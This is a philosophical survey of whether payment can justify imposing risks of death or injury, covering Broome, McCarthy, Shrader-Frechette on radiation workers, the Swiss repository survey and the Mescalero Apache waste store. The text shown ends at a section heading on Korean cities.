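Broome kept the second premise simple by assuming that the victim could not leave the money to anyone. He supported the fourth premise, which is the controversial one, with examples. In one, a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. If the government opens the box, the people named will refuse any offer and the project will fail the test, but if the box stays shut, everyone will accept a small payment and the project will pass. In another, the government wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare fatal disease. It knows from its laboratory who has the disease but hasn't told them, so it can compensate them cheaply for the risk. Broome called this an unfair use of people's ignorance.

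The economists' method also ranks a project that will kill a thousand unknown people above one that will kill a single known person. And if people treat a 1 in 10 million chance of death as no chance, they will ask for no compensation for accepting it. A country of 50 million could then kill five citizens chosen at random and record no cost.

Broome allowed that a project might be worth a death if it spared millions of people great suffering. But he argued that compensation could not justify it, because after the government has paid everyone, somebody is still dead and uncompensated. He compared money with roses. No number of roses would make up for a major loss, but this only shows that roses are a poor measure of big losses.

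Broome described a possible utilitarian reply without endorsing it. Utilitarians care about welfare, so they multiply each sum of money by what a dollar is worth to the person who receives it. For someone who is dead, the sum needed to compensate her is infinite and a dollar is worth nothing. Infinity times zero has no fixed value, so her loss of welfare might be finite. Utilitarians could also ask how much money she would have to lose while alive to be as badly off as death would leave her, an idea Broome called "conceptually staggering".

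### The economists' reply

E. J. Mishan, whose method Broome was attacking, had already defended it by arguing that economists must accept each person as the best judge of her own interest. If she would take $200 for a risk, its cost is $200, even if she has misjudged the odds. *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* traces this argument to a wider doctrine that people's spending shows what they value. Under this doctrine, how people's values are shaped and how income is distributed are outside an economist's professional competence. Broome replied that a victim may know the odds exactly but doesn't know that she is going to die, and that if she did, she would refuse every offer.

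Jones-Lee (1979) answered Broome in the same journal with *Trying to value a life*. The general case for pricing small risks begins with the fact that people face and trade them. Nobody who crosses a road or takes a roofing job knows how it will turn out, and people regularly accept a little danger to save time or earn money. Suppose a project would give 10,000 people $1,000 each and an added 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and each would rather have both than neither. Anyone who blocks the project because one of them will die overrides what all of them want, including the person who would have died.

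Broome's measure would also be useless for almost any decision. Building a bridge always carries some chance of killing a worker, and any chance of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite. An agency still has to choose between a bridge and a hospital, and how much people will give up for their own safety seems relevant to that choice.

An economist can also say that the sealed box is a special case, because someone could open it for nothing and the people exposed would want to look inside before they agreed. In most real projects, nobody has the names. Broome anticipated this objection and answered that it can hardly matter whether people could remove their ignorance today or only tomorrow. This seems less convincing than his other examples, because if a person acts on the best information available, nobody has tricked her, even if she would choose differently a day later.

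But none of these replies changes what happens to the person who dies. Her prospects were good when she took the money, yet she ended up much worse off, so an economist can't claim that the project harmed nobody. Broome's argument, however, was against compensation, and it leaves open the possibility that the agreement of the 10,000 justifies the project. He has continued to object to how governments price lives. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, he criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency because in 2023 it valued lives by what people would pay for them, without adjusting for differences between rich and poor. He argues that officials should compare people's wellbeing directly.

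### McCarthy's right against risk

Handfield and Pisciotta use an example to show why a polluter can escape liability under ordinary negligence law, which depends on who caused which harm. In a similar case, 1,000 people breathe a chemical that raises their chance of a certain cancer from 10 to 15 per cent. About 150 of them get the cancer, 50 because of the chemical. None of the 150 can show that the chemical caused her illness, since it is twice as likely that she would have had it anyway.

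In articles published in 1996 and 1997, McCarthy proposed that each of us has a right not to have others impose risks of harm on us. Under this proposal, anyone who infringes the right owes compensation for the risk itself, whether or not harm follows. Suppose a polluter's chemical raises the cancer risk of each of 1,000 people from 10% to 15%, and each cancer does $300,000 of damage. The polluter could pay all 1,000 people $15,000 now. Or it could pay $100,000 to each of the 150 or so who fall ill, a third of their loss, because the chemical accounts for a third of their risk. Either way it pays about $15 million. For most risks, though, McCarthy preferred a guarantee of full compensation to anyone the risky act actually harms.

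In his theory, payment does not itself make a risk permissible. Someone may impose a risk if the person exposed consents or if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on her, an idea he took from Thomson. Smaller risks require less good to justify them.

If scientists accidentally irradiate Jones, a hospital visitor, and expose her to a risk of fatal cancer, McCarthy thinks they owe her compensation for the risk itself. They should pay her at once, because no later award could make up for her death. But the same payment would not entitle them to irradiate her deliberately. McCarthy thinks that would require her consent, because an ordinary experiment doesn't do enough good to justify irradiating her without it. If Jones does develop the cancer, Broome's objection also applies to her case, since the scientists have paid for the risk of death and not for the death.

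If Jones never gets ill, she may have lost nothing. Steigleder reports an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about workers exposed to a toxin that gives a quarter of them a severe lung disease. In a deterministic world, each worker either has the traits that make him susceptible or does not. Those without the traits were never going to fall ill, so the exposure did them no harm, and the 25 per cent figure describes only the group. It then seems odd to pay every worker as if he had lost something. Claire Finkelstein argues instead that a risk is itself a harm, separate from the injury it may lead to. McCarthy may not need to settle this, because he ties compensation to the infringement of a right, and Perry agrees that imposing a risk can infringe a right without doing harm.

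An infringement may not always create a debt. Spafford imagines a computer glitch that emails someone permission for an act the supposed sender never agreed to. The recipient acts on it in good faith, and the supposed sender suffers a large loss. Spafford thinks the recipient has wronged her, but that it would be unfair to make him bear the whole loss. McCarthy may be able to accept this, since he says the debt arises only "other things being equal" and has reasonable ignorance in mind as an exception. That exception would not cover most drivers or factory owners, who know they put other people at risk.

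### Would it forbid or tax ordinary life?

Steigleder points out that an unqualified right against risk would drastically limit what people may do, because almost everything we do carries some risk for others. McCarthy's solution to this problem is that rights are not absolute. In his example, the pleasure of a Sunday drive justifies a one-in-a-million risk to a man by the road, so the driver infringes the man's right but does nothing wrong.

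McCarthy doesn't limit the right to high risks, although doing so would have let him avoid calling the drive an infringement. He defends this choice with the case of a man who wants to save the cost of disposing of a poisonous chemical safely. If the man dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million chance, so we should expect about one death. If only the neighbour's risk counts as high, a right against high risks would protect the neighbour but give the million people no complaint. McCarthy thinks that if dumping the chemical in the pond is wrong, pouring it into the river must be too, and that the natural explanation is that many small infringements add up.

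Even if the right allows the Sunday drive, it might require the driver to pay for the risk. At $10 million per statistical life, a one in a million chance of death is valued at $10, so the driver would owe the man by the road $10 every week. Everyone else who drove past would owe him money too, and he would owe other people whenever he drove. Under McCarthy's preferred rule, the driver pays only if he hurts someone, which avoids nearly all of these payments. For a 1 in 10,000 risk, he would pay 10,000 times less often.

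A guarantee of payment works well for a broken leg, but the driver is exposing the man to a risk of death. The guarantee can't compensate him once he is dead, for the reason Broome gave, so it doesn't fully compensate him for the risk either. Nozick's market in claims payable after death could get him some money while he is alive, but that would again be an advance payment, less whatever the company kept. So the driver must either pay the $10 or admit that he is imposing a risk he hasn't fully paid for. Most people would probably say that he may drive without paying. McCarthy can agree that the drive is permissible, but then he must explain why the debt lapses, since this driver knows about the risk.

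Handfield and Pisciotta suggest another way to collect the money. Each person who imposes a risk would owe its expected cost, and the money would go to those who are actually injured. In their example, ten drivers each expose the nine others to a 5 per cent chance of a $200 injury. Each driver would owe $10 for each person exposed, and the $900 from all ten would on average cover the four or five injuries expected. A careless driver who happens to miss everyone would then owe as much as an equally careless one who hits somebody. This is still a tax on driving, but compulsory insurance already imposes something like it on car owners.

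## Shrader-Frechette's case against the compensating wage differential, 1985 to 2002

In work published between 1985 and 2002, Kristin Shrader-Frechette of the University of Notre Dame argued that extra pay for danger does not justify the "double standard" of allowing workers higher exposure to a hazard than the public. She wrote about workers, who usually sign a contract and receive a wage, while most of the philosophers who followed Nozick wrote about people such as drivers and polluters, who endanger strangers without asking them.

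Shrader-Frechette objects to treating hazard pay as a reason to protect workers less, not to hazard pay itself. A firm could pay its roofers extra even if the law protected them as well as it protected passers-by.

### Fifty times the public's dose

Her main example is ionising radiation, which can cause cancer. Regulators measure doses in rem or millirem (thousandths of a rem). The average American gets roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources, and more from medical scans. The legal limits cover only the dose that nuclear plants and other licensed users add to these. According to Shrader-Frechette, US rules in 2001 limited this added dose to 100 millirem a year for a member of the public. For a worker, she gives a limit of 2,000 millirem a year averaged over five years, with no more than 5,000 in any one year.

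The 100 and 5,000 millirem limits are correct and still apply in 2026, but the five-year average was never US law. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body that advises governments, recommended it, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to adopt it in 1991. An American worker may therefore legally receive 25,000 millirem over five years, while the ICRP recommends a limit of 10,000. Shrader-Frechette's mistake made the American double standard look milder than it was. *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* (Shrader-Frechette and Persson 2001) correctly attributes the average to the ICRP.

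She also claims that protection for workers had been getting worse since 1990, because the public standard had gone from ten times to fifty times stricter than the workers' standard. But cutting the public limit from 500 millirem to 100 would widen the gap by that much without raising any worker's dose. The wider gap may be unfair, but it doesn't show that workers were in more danger than before.

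Shrader-Frechette thinks the gap exists largely because American policymakers believe that higher pay makes up for higher exposure. The NRC, however, says it set its 1991 worker limit so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would be roughly the same as the risk of death in industries without radiation. That comparison doesn't involve wages, but it justifies the limit only if the risks in those other industries are acceptable. Someone defending those risks might well argue that those workers are also paid for the danger.

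*Trimming Exposure Data, Putting Radiation Workers at Risk* (Shrader-Frechette 2007) cites an ICRP estimate that a year at 5,000 millirem, the American limit for workers, causes about one additional fatal cancer among every 500 people exposed. If risk rises in proportion to dose, a year at the public limit causes one among 25,000. At $10 million per statistical life, a worker would need an extra $20,000 for a year at the worker limit and $400 for a year at the public limit. Most nuclear workers receive far less than the law allows. In an international study of 407,391 of them, the average total dose was about 2,000 millirem, less than half of what an American worker may receive in one year.

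In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its radiation rules. In July 2026, the agency proposed keeping both dose limits but dropping the requirement to hold doses "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA (NRC 2026). Under ALARA, a plant that could cheaply cut a worker's dose from 1,000 millirem to 500 was supposed to do so, even though both doses are well under the limit. The new system would require more precautions as doses pass set thresholds. Workers could also exceed the annual limit in some years if their doses stayed within limits covering several years.

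The American Institute of Physics reports that plants could cite cost to justify leaving out further protection, and that the proposal gives $5,200 per rem avoided for one person as an example of a reasonable threshold. By the ICRP's estimate, that is about $13 million per death prevented. The figure would guide spending on protection, and workers would not receive it as pay.

The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons plants in Shrader-Frechette's test case, has already stopped using ALARA, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. An industry spokesman quoted there says that plants will keep reducing doses anyway, and they have some reason to, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. But ALARA mattered more to workers than to the public, because the gap between usual doses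 and the legal limit is much larger for workers.

### The defences she examines

Shrader-Frechette gives most attention to what she calls the exploitation-avoidance argument. Its defenders admit that an unregulated market can treat workers badly, and they rely on information to prevent this. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Employers can exploit workers who don't know how dangerous their jobs are.
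2. Workers who do know can hold out for enough extra pay or go elsewhere, so they end up in jobs whose pay and danger suit them.
3. A worker who knowingly accepts a danger for extra pay has consented to it, and nobody has exploited her.
4. The law may let people face greater dangers than the public if they have consented and been paid.
5. So the law may allow well-informed workers higher exposures than the public.

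She agrees that information matters, but she mainly attacks the third step, because she thinks a worker can know the danger and accept the money without having a real choice.

In *Risky business*, Shrader-Frechette (2002) examines a market-efficiency argument whose central premise is that workers willingly trade safety for money. If they do, and if firms remove a danger whenever that costs less than paying the extra wages, then workers already have as much safety as they are willing to pay for. The conclusion is that holding workplaces to the public's safety standard would waste money, because workers would prefer higher pay to more protection.

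She also considers a welfare argument. In one version, workers who take dangerous jobs must think these jobs better for them than the alternatives, and they are usually the best judges of this. If nobody else is harmed, letting them take the jobs makes them better off and nobody worse off, so the law should allow it.

An objection to one of these arguments may not apply to another. For example, a labourer with no other offer may not have consented freely to a dangerous job, but he may still be better off taking it. Ignorance is a problem for all three arguments, because a worker who doesn't know about a danger can't consent to it, price it or judge whether the job is good for her.

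### What employers tell workers

Shrader-Frechette estimates that nearly 100,000 Americans die each year because of unsafe workplaces. In her sources, injuries cause 7,000 to 11,000 of these deaths and diseases, the less visible danger, cause 62,000 to 86,000, so the total could be as low as 69,000.

Employers have sometimes known much more about the risks than their workers. Shrader-Frechette reports that company doctors at a Johns-Manville asbestos factory spent decades covering up illnesses caused by the work. American dye workers were still handling cancer-causing ingredients decades after Japan and other countries had banned those ingredients from workplaces. Employers also have a reason to withhold information, since full information might drive workers away.

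Firms often told workers that, according to national statistics, they were safer at work than at home. The comparison was accurate, but it could mislead a worker about her own risk. The figure for work averaged miners with office staff, so a miner could not use it to judge the risk of mining. The figure for homes included infants and very old people, who are more likely to die wherever they are.

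A defender of the wage differential can reply that the remedy is better information, because if the law made firms tell workers about the dangers, firms would have to reduce them or pay workers more for facing them. Shrader-Frechette doubts that this would work well, because people in the most dangerous jobs tend to have less schooling and may find the risks hard to understand. That seems a weak reason to give up on explaining the risks instead of explaining them more clearly.

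In her 2007 article she herself proposes a remedy of this kind, a national register of radiation doses. Many American employers measured airborne radioactive material with one fixed monitor for a whole area. If the monitor was far from the most exposed workers, it could underestimate concentrations by a factor of a thousand. Workers known as "jumpers" moved between plants several times a year and were responsible for reporting their own earlier doses. A register would follow each worker from job to job, and could later include medical radiation.

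She argues that medical doses matter because two people in the same job can face very different dangers. If one of them has had radiotherapy for cancer, his average risk of cancer over ten years could be six times the other's, and he should know this. But if risk rises in proportion to dose, as she assumes, another 1,000 millirem adds the same amount to each worker's chance of cancer, whatever doses they received before. His medical history alone therefore doesn't show that he should get a larger premium.

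### "It won't happen to me"

Shrader-Frechette next objects that workers who know the figures still tend to think that accidents happen to other people. A roofer may know that one roofer in 2,000 dies each year but believe that her own chance is much smaller because she is careful. She then asks for too little extra pay, for the reason Adam Smith gave when he wrote about people's confidence in their own luck. Repeating the average won't help if she thinks it doesn't apply to her.

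Some roofers who think they are safer than average are right, because accident rates vary with skill and care. But not all roofers can be safer than average, so if most of them underestimate their own risk, the wage for the whole trade will probably be too low. Care protects workers less against radiation, because a worker can follow every instruction and still inhale radioactive material that nobody has measured.

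Shrader-Frechette concludes that many informed workers are not making "wholly voluntary" decisions. This sets a high standard for a voluntary decision. People marry, start businesses and ride motorcycles with too much confidence in their luck, and we don't usually call those choices involuntary. It seems more accurate to say that the roofer chose freely but misjudged the odds. Her mistake still matters to the market-efficiency and welfare arguments, because both depend on her judging the danger correctly.

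### One employer in the valley

Her most important objection is that many workers lack the background conditions for a free choice. Her example is the coal miners of Appalachia, a poor mountain region in the eastern United States. Residents generally had to work in the mines or move away, because the area had few other industries and offered little training for other work. Corporations based elsewhere owned about 80 per cent of the land and mineral rights and controlled the jobs. The labour market was a monopsony, meaning that it had a single dominant buyer, the mining company.

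Suppose that in a town with many employers, safe work pays $20 an hour and a mine has to offer $24 to attract anyone. In a valley where the mine is the only large employer, the best alternative might be casual work at $12, and the mine could fill its jobs at $16. Both groups of miners earn $4 more than their best alternative, so comparing jobs within each place would give the same premium. But the miners in the valley do dangerous work for less than safe work pays in the town. They could move to get the $20, but they might have to leave their families and struggle to sell their houses.

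Shrader-Frechette thinks even a generously paid miner who knew all the dangers would probably not be making a "minimally voluntary" choice. She draws on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that a procedure can be just only if the institutions around it are just. On this view, we can't tell whether a wage bargain is fair by looking only at what the miner knew and what he agreed to.

This seems too strong as a claim about choice. A patient who will die without an operation has no good alternative, but doctors still accept her consent as valid. The miner's case differs because the surgeon did not cause the patient's illness, while a company that owns most of the land may have helped keep other employers out and can profit from their absence. That gives the miner a serious complaint about the company's power and the wage it offers. It doesn't follow that he didn't choose the job, and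 a miner who weighed his options carefully might resent being told that he didn't.

Shrader-Frechette also faces the objection that taking away a risky job can leave a poor worker worse off. If regulators demanded safety measures that the mine could not afford, it might close, and the miner's pay would fall from $16 an hour to $12. His lack of alternatives makes his consent doubtful, but it also makes losing the job so bad for him. This is the strongest form of the welfare argument because it doesn't depend on whether he consents freely.

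But stricter rules don't always close a workplace. The mine in the example pays $8 an hour less than it would have to in a town with competition, so it may be able to buy safer equipment out of its profits. Shrader-Frechette points out that Sweden and Germany had some of the strictest limits on chemicals at work, and their workers were among the most productive in the world. German limits were often a tenth of the American ones or lower. She asks whether such limits might cost more than workers and consumers would willingly pay, but she does not answer the question in her article. National figures don't settle it for a particular mine either, since a rich country can prosper while some of its mines close.

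### Why the poor take the worst jobs

Shrader-Frechette observes that, dangerous sports aside, people become less willing to accept extreme danger as their incomes rise. Shrader-Frechette and Persson add that most American uranium miners were Native Americans, many of them from communities with high unemployment and little schooling. If people took dangerous jobs just because they didn't mind danger, we would expect more well-off people to hold them.

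Economists can accept this evidence because their theory predicts it. In Thaler and Rosen's model, a poorer worker accepts the same risk for less pay. Economists would say she needs the money more and has made a sensible choice, while Shrader-Frechette would say her poverty has pushed her into the job. Both can be true. Data on who works where can't settle which matters more, because the disagreement is about whether a choice someone makes because she is poor can justify exposing her to danger.

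Shrader-Frechette and Persson also make a testable claim about pay. They cite research from the early 1980s to argue that the wage premium for risk exists for workers who are white, male, young, unionised and college-educated, but disappears for those who are not. An average could hide this difference. If 500 workers each get $2,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and another 500 get nothing for the same risk, the average premium is $1,000. A researcher who divided that average by the risk would report a value of $10 million per statistical life, although half the workers were paid nothing for the risk.

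### Payment and wrongful acts

Shrader-Frechette also argues that consent and payment can't make a wrong act right. Her example is an experiment on people that has no medical benefit for them. If such an experiment is wrong, she writes, it remains wrong even if the subjects agreed to it and were paid. She allows that their consent and the payment make it less bad.

The principle is plausible, but the example is weak. Healthy volunteers regularly take part in early drug trials for money, and many people think these trials are acceptable because the volunteers consented and the danger is limited. An experiment that would probably kill the volunteer is a better example, since most people would condemn it even if the volunteer had consented. The principle then shows only that payment is not always enough. Shrader-Frechette would still need to show that exposing a worker to 5,000 millirem is more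 like the deadly experiment than the drug trial.

She also mentions critics who say that paying people to take risks at work is little different from murder for hire. The comparison is misleading because in murder for hire, the money goes to the killer and the victim has not agreed to anything.

Some of the danger may also fall on people who receive no wage. Shrader-Frechette and Persson report the argument that society cannot properly protect children if radiation damages their parents' reproductive cells. They note that scientists had never conclusively shown inherited damage from radiation in humans, so this part of the risk may be very small. The danger to a child in the womb is better established, and once a worker said she was pregnant, European rules required employers to protect the child to a level comparable to that for the public. This fits the view that only someone who has agreed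 to a risk should bear more of it than other people, since a worker can't consent for her child by signing a contract.

### The nuclear weapons workers

Shrader-Frechette tests the exploitation-avoidance argument on about 600,000 current and former workers at the Department of Energy's nuclear plants and laboratories, most of which made or designed weapons. She expects these workers to have fared better than most, because they worked directly or indirectly for one of the richest governments. About a sixth of them belonged to a union, roughly the same share as among American workers generally. She reasons that if informed consent to danger was missing even there, it is probably missing in many other workplaces.

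Shrader-Frechette's most detailed example is the Mound plant in Miamisburg, Ohio. Between 1991 and 1994, workers there were cleaning up dangerous materials, including the radioactive metal actinium-227. They gave samples to be tested for actinium-227 in their bodies, but the contractor that ran the plant left the samples on a shelf. When it had them analysed in 1994, 15 of the 31 workers tested positive. The contractor then kept the results from the Department of Energy for nine months.

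A government team found that the plant had given workers no reports of their exposure for three years. The contractor promised improvements in 1996, but in May 1997 the department found that it was still undercounting doses and not testing everyone. The department fined the contractor $112,000. Another company took over that year, and the department later discovered that the new company had left some workers' samples unanalysed for up to two years.

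Records elsewhere were no better. Fernald, another weapons plant in Ohio, had complete exposure data for only 150 of its several thousand workers, and its operators said their dose monitors could be wrong by 100 per cent in either direction. Contractors applied "correction factors" that lowered the recorded doses, in some cases to impossible values below zero. The department often entered a zero when a dose was missing, so a zero in a worker's file could mean either no radiation or an unknown dose.

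Nobody could have worked out the risk, or the right advance payment for it, from these records. Because the evidence had not yet been examined, a Mound worker who had inhaled actinium could not have used it to ask for more money, and the contractor could not have calculated what to offer.

Department officials admitted that workers who raised safety problems had faced threats to their jobs and security clearances. According to testimony in Congress, the department reimbursed $50 million in legal costs for fighting workers' safety complaints in one three-year period. These workers often had too little information to decide whether to leave and good reason not to complain, although economists usually argue that a worker in a dangerous job can complain, ask for more money or leave.

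McShane, in *Environmental Justice*, a review of Shrader-Frechette's 2002 book of the same name, reports the book's argument that wages at these plants did not rise in proportion to estimates of the risk. This doesn't show that the workers received no premium, and the economists' theory can explain it, because in that theory wages respond only to dangers that workers know about. It therefore supports Shrader-Frechette's complaint about information more than a general claim that dangerous work doesn't pay extra.

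In 2000, Congress created a programme to pay nuclear workers after they fell ill. President Clinton had promised in April that if a worker's dose record was missing, the government would assume the highest level. The programme opened on 31 July 2001. Shrader-Frechette doubted that it would work well, because the department and the companies that ran the plants still controlled the records that workers needed for their claims.

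The programme gave these workers ex post compensation regardless of any premium in their wages. Unlike Chief Justice Shaw in Farwell's case, Congress did not treat the workers' wages as having already compensated them for the risk. But even Shaw had left open what an employer would owe for its own gross negligence, so the programme does not prove that an honestly disclosed risk would require a second payment.

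An obvious objection to the case study is that one badly run employer doesn't refute a general theory. Shrader-Frechette partly answers this by citing congressional hearings that found safety failures at virtually all of the department's sites, so Mound was not unusual. But her reason for expecting the department to treat its workers unusually well is weak. The department made secret weapons and largely regulated itself, and congressional auditors concluded that it had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny of its poor safety record. A private factory with outside inspectors might do better. In *Risky business* she limits her conclusion accordingly, writing that the market-efficiency argument fails "at least in the case of" US nuclear workers.

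### If the premium is real

Several of Shrader-Frechette's claims are factual, and further evidence could disprove them. These include her claims that firms hide dangers, that workers underestimate their own risk, that miners have nowhere else to work, and that some groups receive no premium. Her moral claims are that consent requires fair background conditions as well as information, and that payment can't justify an act that is wrong for other reasons. Wage data can't refute these moral claims, but using them to show that a particular workplace is unjust still requires some facts about it.

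If economists showed beyond doubt that dangerous jobs pay more for every group of workers, Shrader-Frechette would have to give up her claim that the premium disappears for the least privileged. Her claim about ignorance would also look weaker for those dangers, since wages could hardly rise with a risk that no one had noticed. But the miners in the valley would still earn their $4 premium and have nowhere else to go. Her conclusion that a premium alone does not justify the double standard would still hold, because it does not depend on the premium being absent.

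At the end of *Workplace Pollution*, Shrader-Frechette writes that the case for the wage differential would be "much stronger" if ethics and law required society to try to guarantee the conditions for informed consent at work. Her model is medicine, where doctors must tell patients about the dangers of a treatment. She thinks an employer who hides a danger similarly betrays a duty to the worker.

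The comparison with medical consent supports some of her demands better than others. An employer's duty to disclose dangers is easy to defend. A doctor is supposed to act for the patient, while an employer bargains with the worker and has its own interests, but even someone selling a car shouldn't hide faulty brakes. Medical consent does not, however, require the patient to have several good options or an adequate income, which are the conditions missing in Appalachia. A disclosure law would help the workers at Mound much more than the miners, who would also need other employers or enough income to refuse the job.

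Even if the wage defence fails, there may be other reasons to set a higher dose limit for workers than for the public. The public includes infants, who can't be trained or given protective clothing, and cutting the dose of someone who works beside a reactor may cost far more than cutting the dose of someone who lives a mile away. A regulator could defend a higher limit for workers on these grounds, but would have to do so without claiming that wages already compensate them for the danger.

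## Paying communities to accept hazardous sites, 1980s to 2000s

A roofing firm needs only one willing person for each job, and anyone who dislikes the offer can turn it down. But a company that buries waste beside a town exposes everyone who lives there. The town usually decides by a vote or through its officials, and if it accepts the site, residents who objected must live beside the waste too. They can avoid it only by moving, which may mean leaving relatives and selling a house that is worth less because of the dump.

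Suppose five households would need $500, $1,000, $2,000, $6,000 and $20,000 to be as well off with the dump as without it. The company offers each household $2,500 and wins the vote three to two. It pays $12,500 in total, but the last two households are $3,500 and $17,500 short of full compensation. In Thaler and Rosen's labour market, people like them would not have applied for the dangerous job.

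Requiring everyone to agree would protect the last two households, but then any household could hold out for most of the company's profit. Towns decide other matters, such as taxes, by majority vote, so a vote may well give a town the authority to accept a dump. But the people who voted no still haven't agreed to the risk, and a defender of the payment can't say that they, like the roofer, took the money knowing what it was for.

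### The Swiss survey

*The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) describes a 1993 survey of 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, about a plan to bury low- and medium-level radioactive waste nearby. Interviewers asked residents whether they would vote to accept the site if experts had examined it and parliament had chosen it. They then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident. Some were offered $2,175 a year, others $4,350 or $6,525. The middle sum was nearly a month's median income among those surveyed.

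Acceptance fell from 50.8 per cent without payment to 24.6 per cent with it, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the study. At least 80 of the 305 respondents would therefore have accepted the waste without payment but refused it with payment. The size of the offer made no clear difference. Interviewers raised it to as much as $8,700 for those who had refused, but only one person accepted. In a second survey, of 206 people in other places being considered for a repository, acceptance fell less, from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

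This is odd if payment works as it does in the roofing example. A roofer who would go up for $22 an hour would hardly refuse $25. Some villagers may have been willing to accept a loss for the country's sake, but the money would have reduced that loss. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. In discussing his claim, the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed that the effect of a payment adds to the effect of generosity, but the Swiss answers suggest that payment can also reduce generosity.

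The survey has weaknesses, since its questions were hypothetical and people who hear the same question twice within minutes may think the interviewer expects a different answer. In the mid-1990s, most Wolfenschiessen voters supported the real project, with payments to the community on offer. But voters in the surrounding canton blocked the repository in 1995 and again in 2002.

### Duty, bribery or a warning

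Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that money displaced civic duty. Without an offer, a villager might think that the waste has to go somewhere and that her village should do its part. If she is offered $2,175 a year, she may consider only whether that is enough for her, and decide that it isn't. A payment then has to make up for the sense of duty it has weakened before it can increase support.

People may also have seen the offer as a bribe. Sachs (1996), in *The Mescalero Apache Indians and Monitored Retrievable Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, cites research by Doug Easterling and Howard Kunreuther on Americans who opposed a nuclear waste repository. Offering them plain cash could increase their opposition, because it seemed to treat life as something for sale.

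The offer may also have made people think the site was dangerous. A villager who can't judge the geology might reason that nobody pays thousands of dollars a year to people who live beside something harmless. Bolle's alternative account of why payment can make people less willing treats prices more generally as signals. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested the idea by asking respondents whether they saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk, and only about 6 per cent did. That counts against it, though people don't always know why they changed their minds. The flat response to larger sums doesn't settle the matter either, since a bigger offer could frighten people about as much as it tempted them.

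Each explanation has different implications. If the offer was a warning, the villagers may have answered more carefully the second time, and reliable information about the danger might restore support. If it felt like a bribe, a clinic or a guarantee of house prices might work better than cash. If it displaced a sense of duty, a government would do better to ask for agreement first and discuss money afterwards. The fall in acceptance does not mean, under any of these explanations, that the villagers were holding out for a better price.

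### A store for spent fuel in New Mexico

In 1987 the US Congress created the post of Nuclear Waste Negotiator to find a volunteer to host a temporary, above-ground store for spent reactor fuel. The host would get at least $5 million a year before the waste arrived and $10 million a year while the store was running (Gowda and Easterling 1998, *Nuclear Waste and Native America*). The first negotiator, David Leroy, also offered $100,000 grants to communities that only wanted to study the idea.

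No state governor volunteered. Four counties applied for grants, but the governors of Wyoming and Utah stopped two of them from going further. Angry voters in Grant County, North Dakota, removed all three commissioners who had applied, and their replacements ended the study but kept the $100,000 grant. Governors had no veto over Native American tribes, so tribes were soon almost the only candidates left. Sachs thinks that the process steered the waste towards them and that Congress would have caused an uproar by openly ordering the same result.

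The Mescalero Apache, a tribe of about 3,000 people in New Mexico, went furthest. After Congress cancelled the grants in 1993, the tribe's leaders negotiated directly with a group of electricity companies. The store would have held 20,000 tonnes of fuel for up to 40 years, and the leaders expected the tribe to earn $250 million from it. That is about $2,100 a year for each member, close to the smallest Swiss offer, although the money would have gone to the tribe, not to individuals.

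On 31 January 1995 the members voted against the project by 490 to 362. The leaders organised a petition for another vote, and less than six weeks later the members approved the project by 593 to 372. The talks collapsed over business terms in April 1996, and the store was never built.

### Need, threats and the right to decide

Shrader-Frechette discussed the case in *Environmental Justice and Native Americans* (1996) and again in her 2002 book. According to McShane, she argued in the book that severe economic need and threats against opponents coerced the tribe.

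The argument from need applies her view that a free choice requires fair background conditions. Sachs reports that nearly half of the tribe lived below the poverty line and that unemployment was around 30 per cent. The median household income was $14,364, compared with $35,225 nationally. The federal government, which made the first offer, was also partly responsible for that poverty. In that respect it resembled the mining company in Appalachia.

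Many Native Americans rejected this kind of argument. Kevin Gover and Jana Walker, two Native American lawyers whom Sachs quotes, found it "unspeakably arrogant" of environmentalists to assume that a tribe that accepts waste must have misunderstood the danger or been tricked. *How Tribal Principles of Environmental Justice Guide Tribal Government Decisions* similarly holds that elected tribal leaders and members must judge for themselves how environmental racism affects them. Sachs largely agrees, arguing that we can't support open negotiation and fair payment and then object when a poor community volunteers. He thinks critics really dislike the inequality that makes only poor communities willing, and blocking the deal leaves that inequality in place.

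Sachs concedes that a community could be too poor for its decision to be called a choice. He doubts that the Mescalero were that poor, because they owned a ski resort, a sawmill and a luxury hotel with a casino. Grace Thorpe, a Native American campaigner against the waste stores, said the Mescalero didn't need the waste. Other tribes turned the money down. Gowda and Easterling report that fewer than 5 per cent of eligible tribes applied for grants, and that eight of the 13 that received the first grant dropped out after studying the idea.

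More tribes would have pursued the offer if poverty alone had made it irresistible. But Sachs also concedes that the Mescalero would very probably have ignored the project if they had been two or three times richer. Need clearly made the offer more attractive, as Thaler and Rosen's model would predict. Whether need also made the tribe's acceptance unfree depends on how many other options a community must have for its decision to count as its own. The tribe's businesses gave it appreciably more options than any plausible minimum.

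The evidence of threats is more damaging. The official who ran the petition for the second vote controlled 60 per cent of the housing on the reservation and sent 20 tribal employees to collect signatures during working hours. Opponents who worked for the tribe lost their jobs. A committee appointed by the tribe's president, who strongly supported the project, counted the ballots in secret. Before the first vote, members received only a two-page summary of the agreement, which did not mention that the electricity companies would hold five of the nine seats on the store's board.

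Sachs concludes that intimidation and control of information appear to have reversed the first result. The right to decide belongs to the whole tribe, so it protects the tribe from outside interference but doesn't excuse leaders who pressure their own members. Some members of the tribe also criticized the intimidation, and the charge of outside interference doesn't apply to them.

Even a fair vote would have left out the neighbours. Ruidoso, a town of 5,000 people about 30 miles from the proposed store, depended on tourists and expected to lose some of them. Its residents would have had no vote and received no payment. Sachs considers paying people less the further away they live, but any such scheme needs an outer limit, and some people will always live just beyond it.

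### Four Korean cities compete

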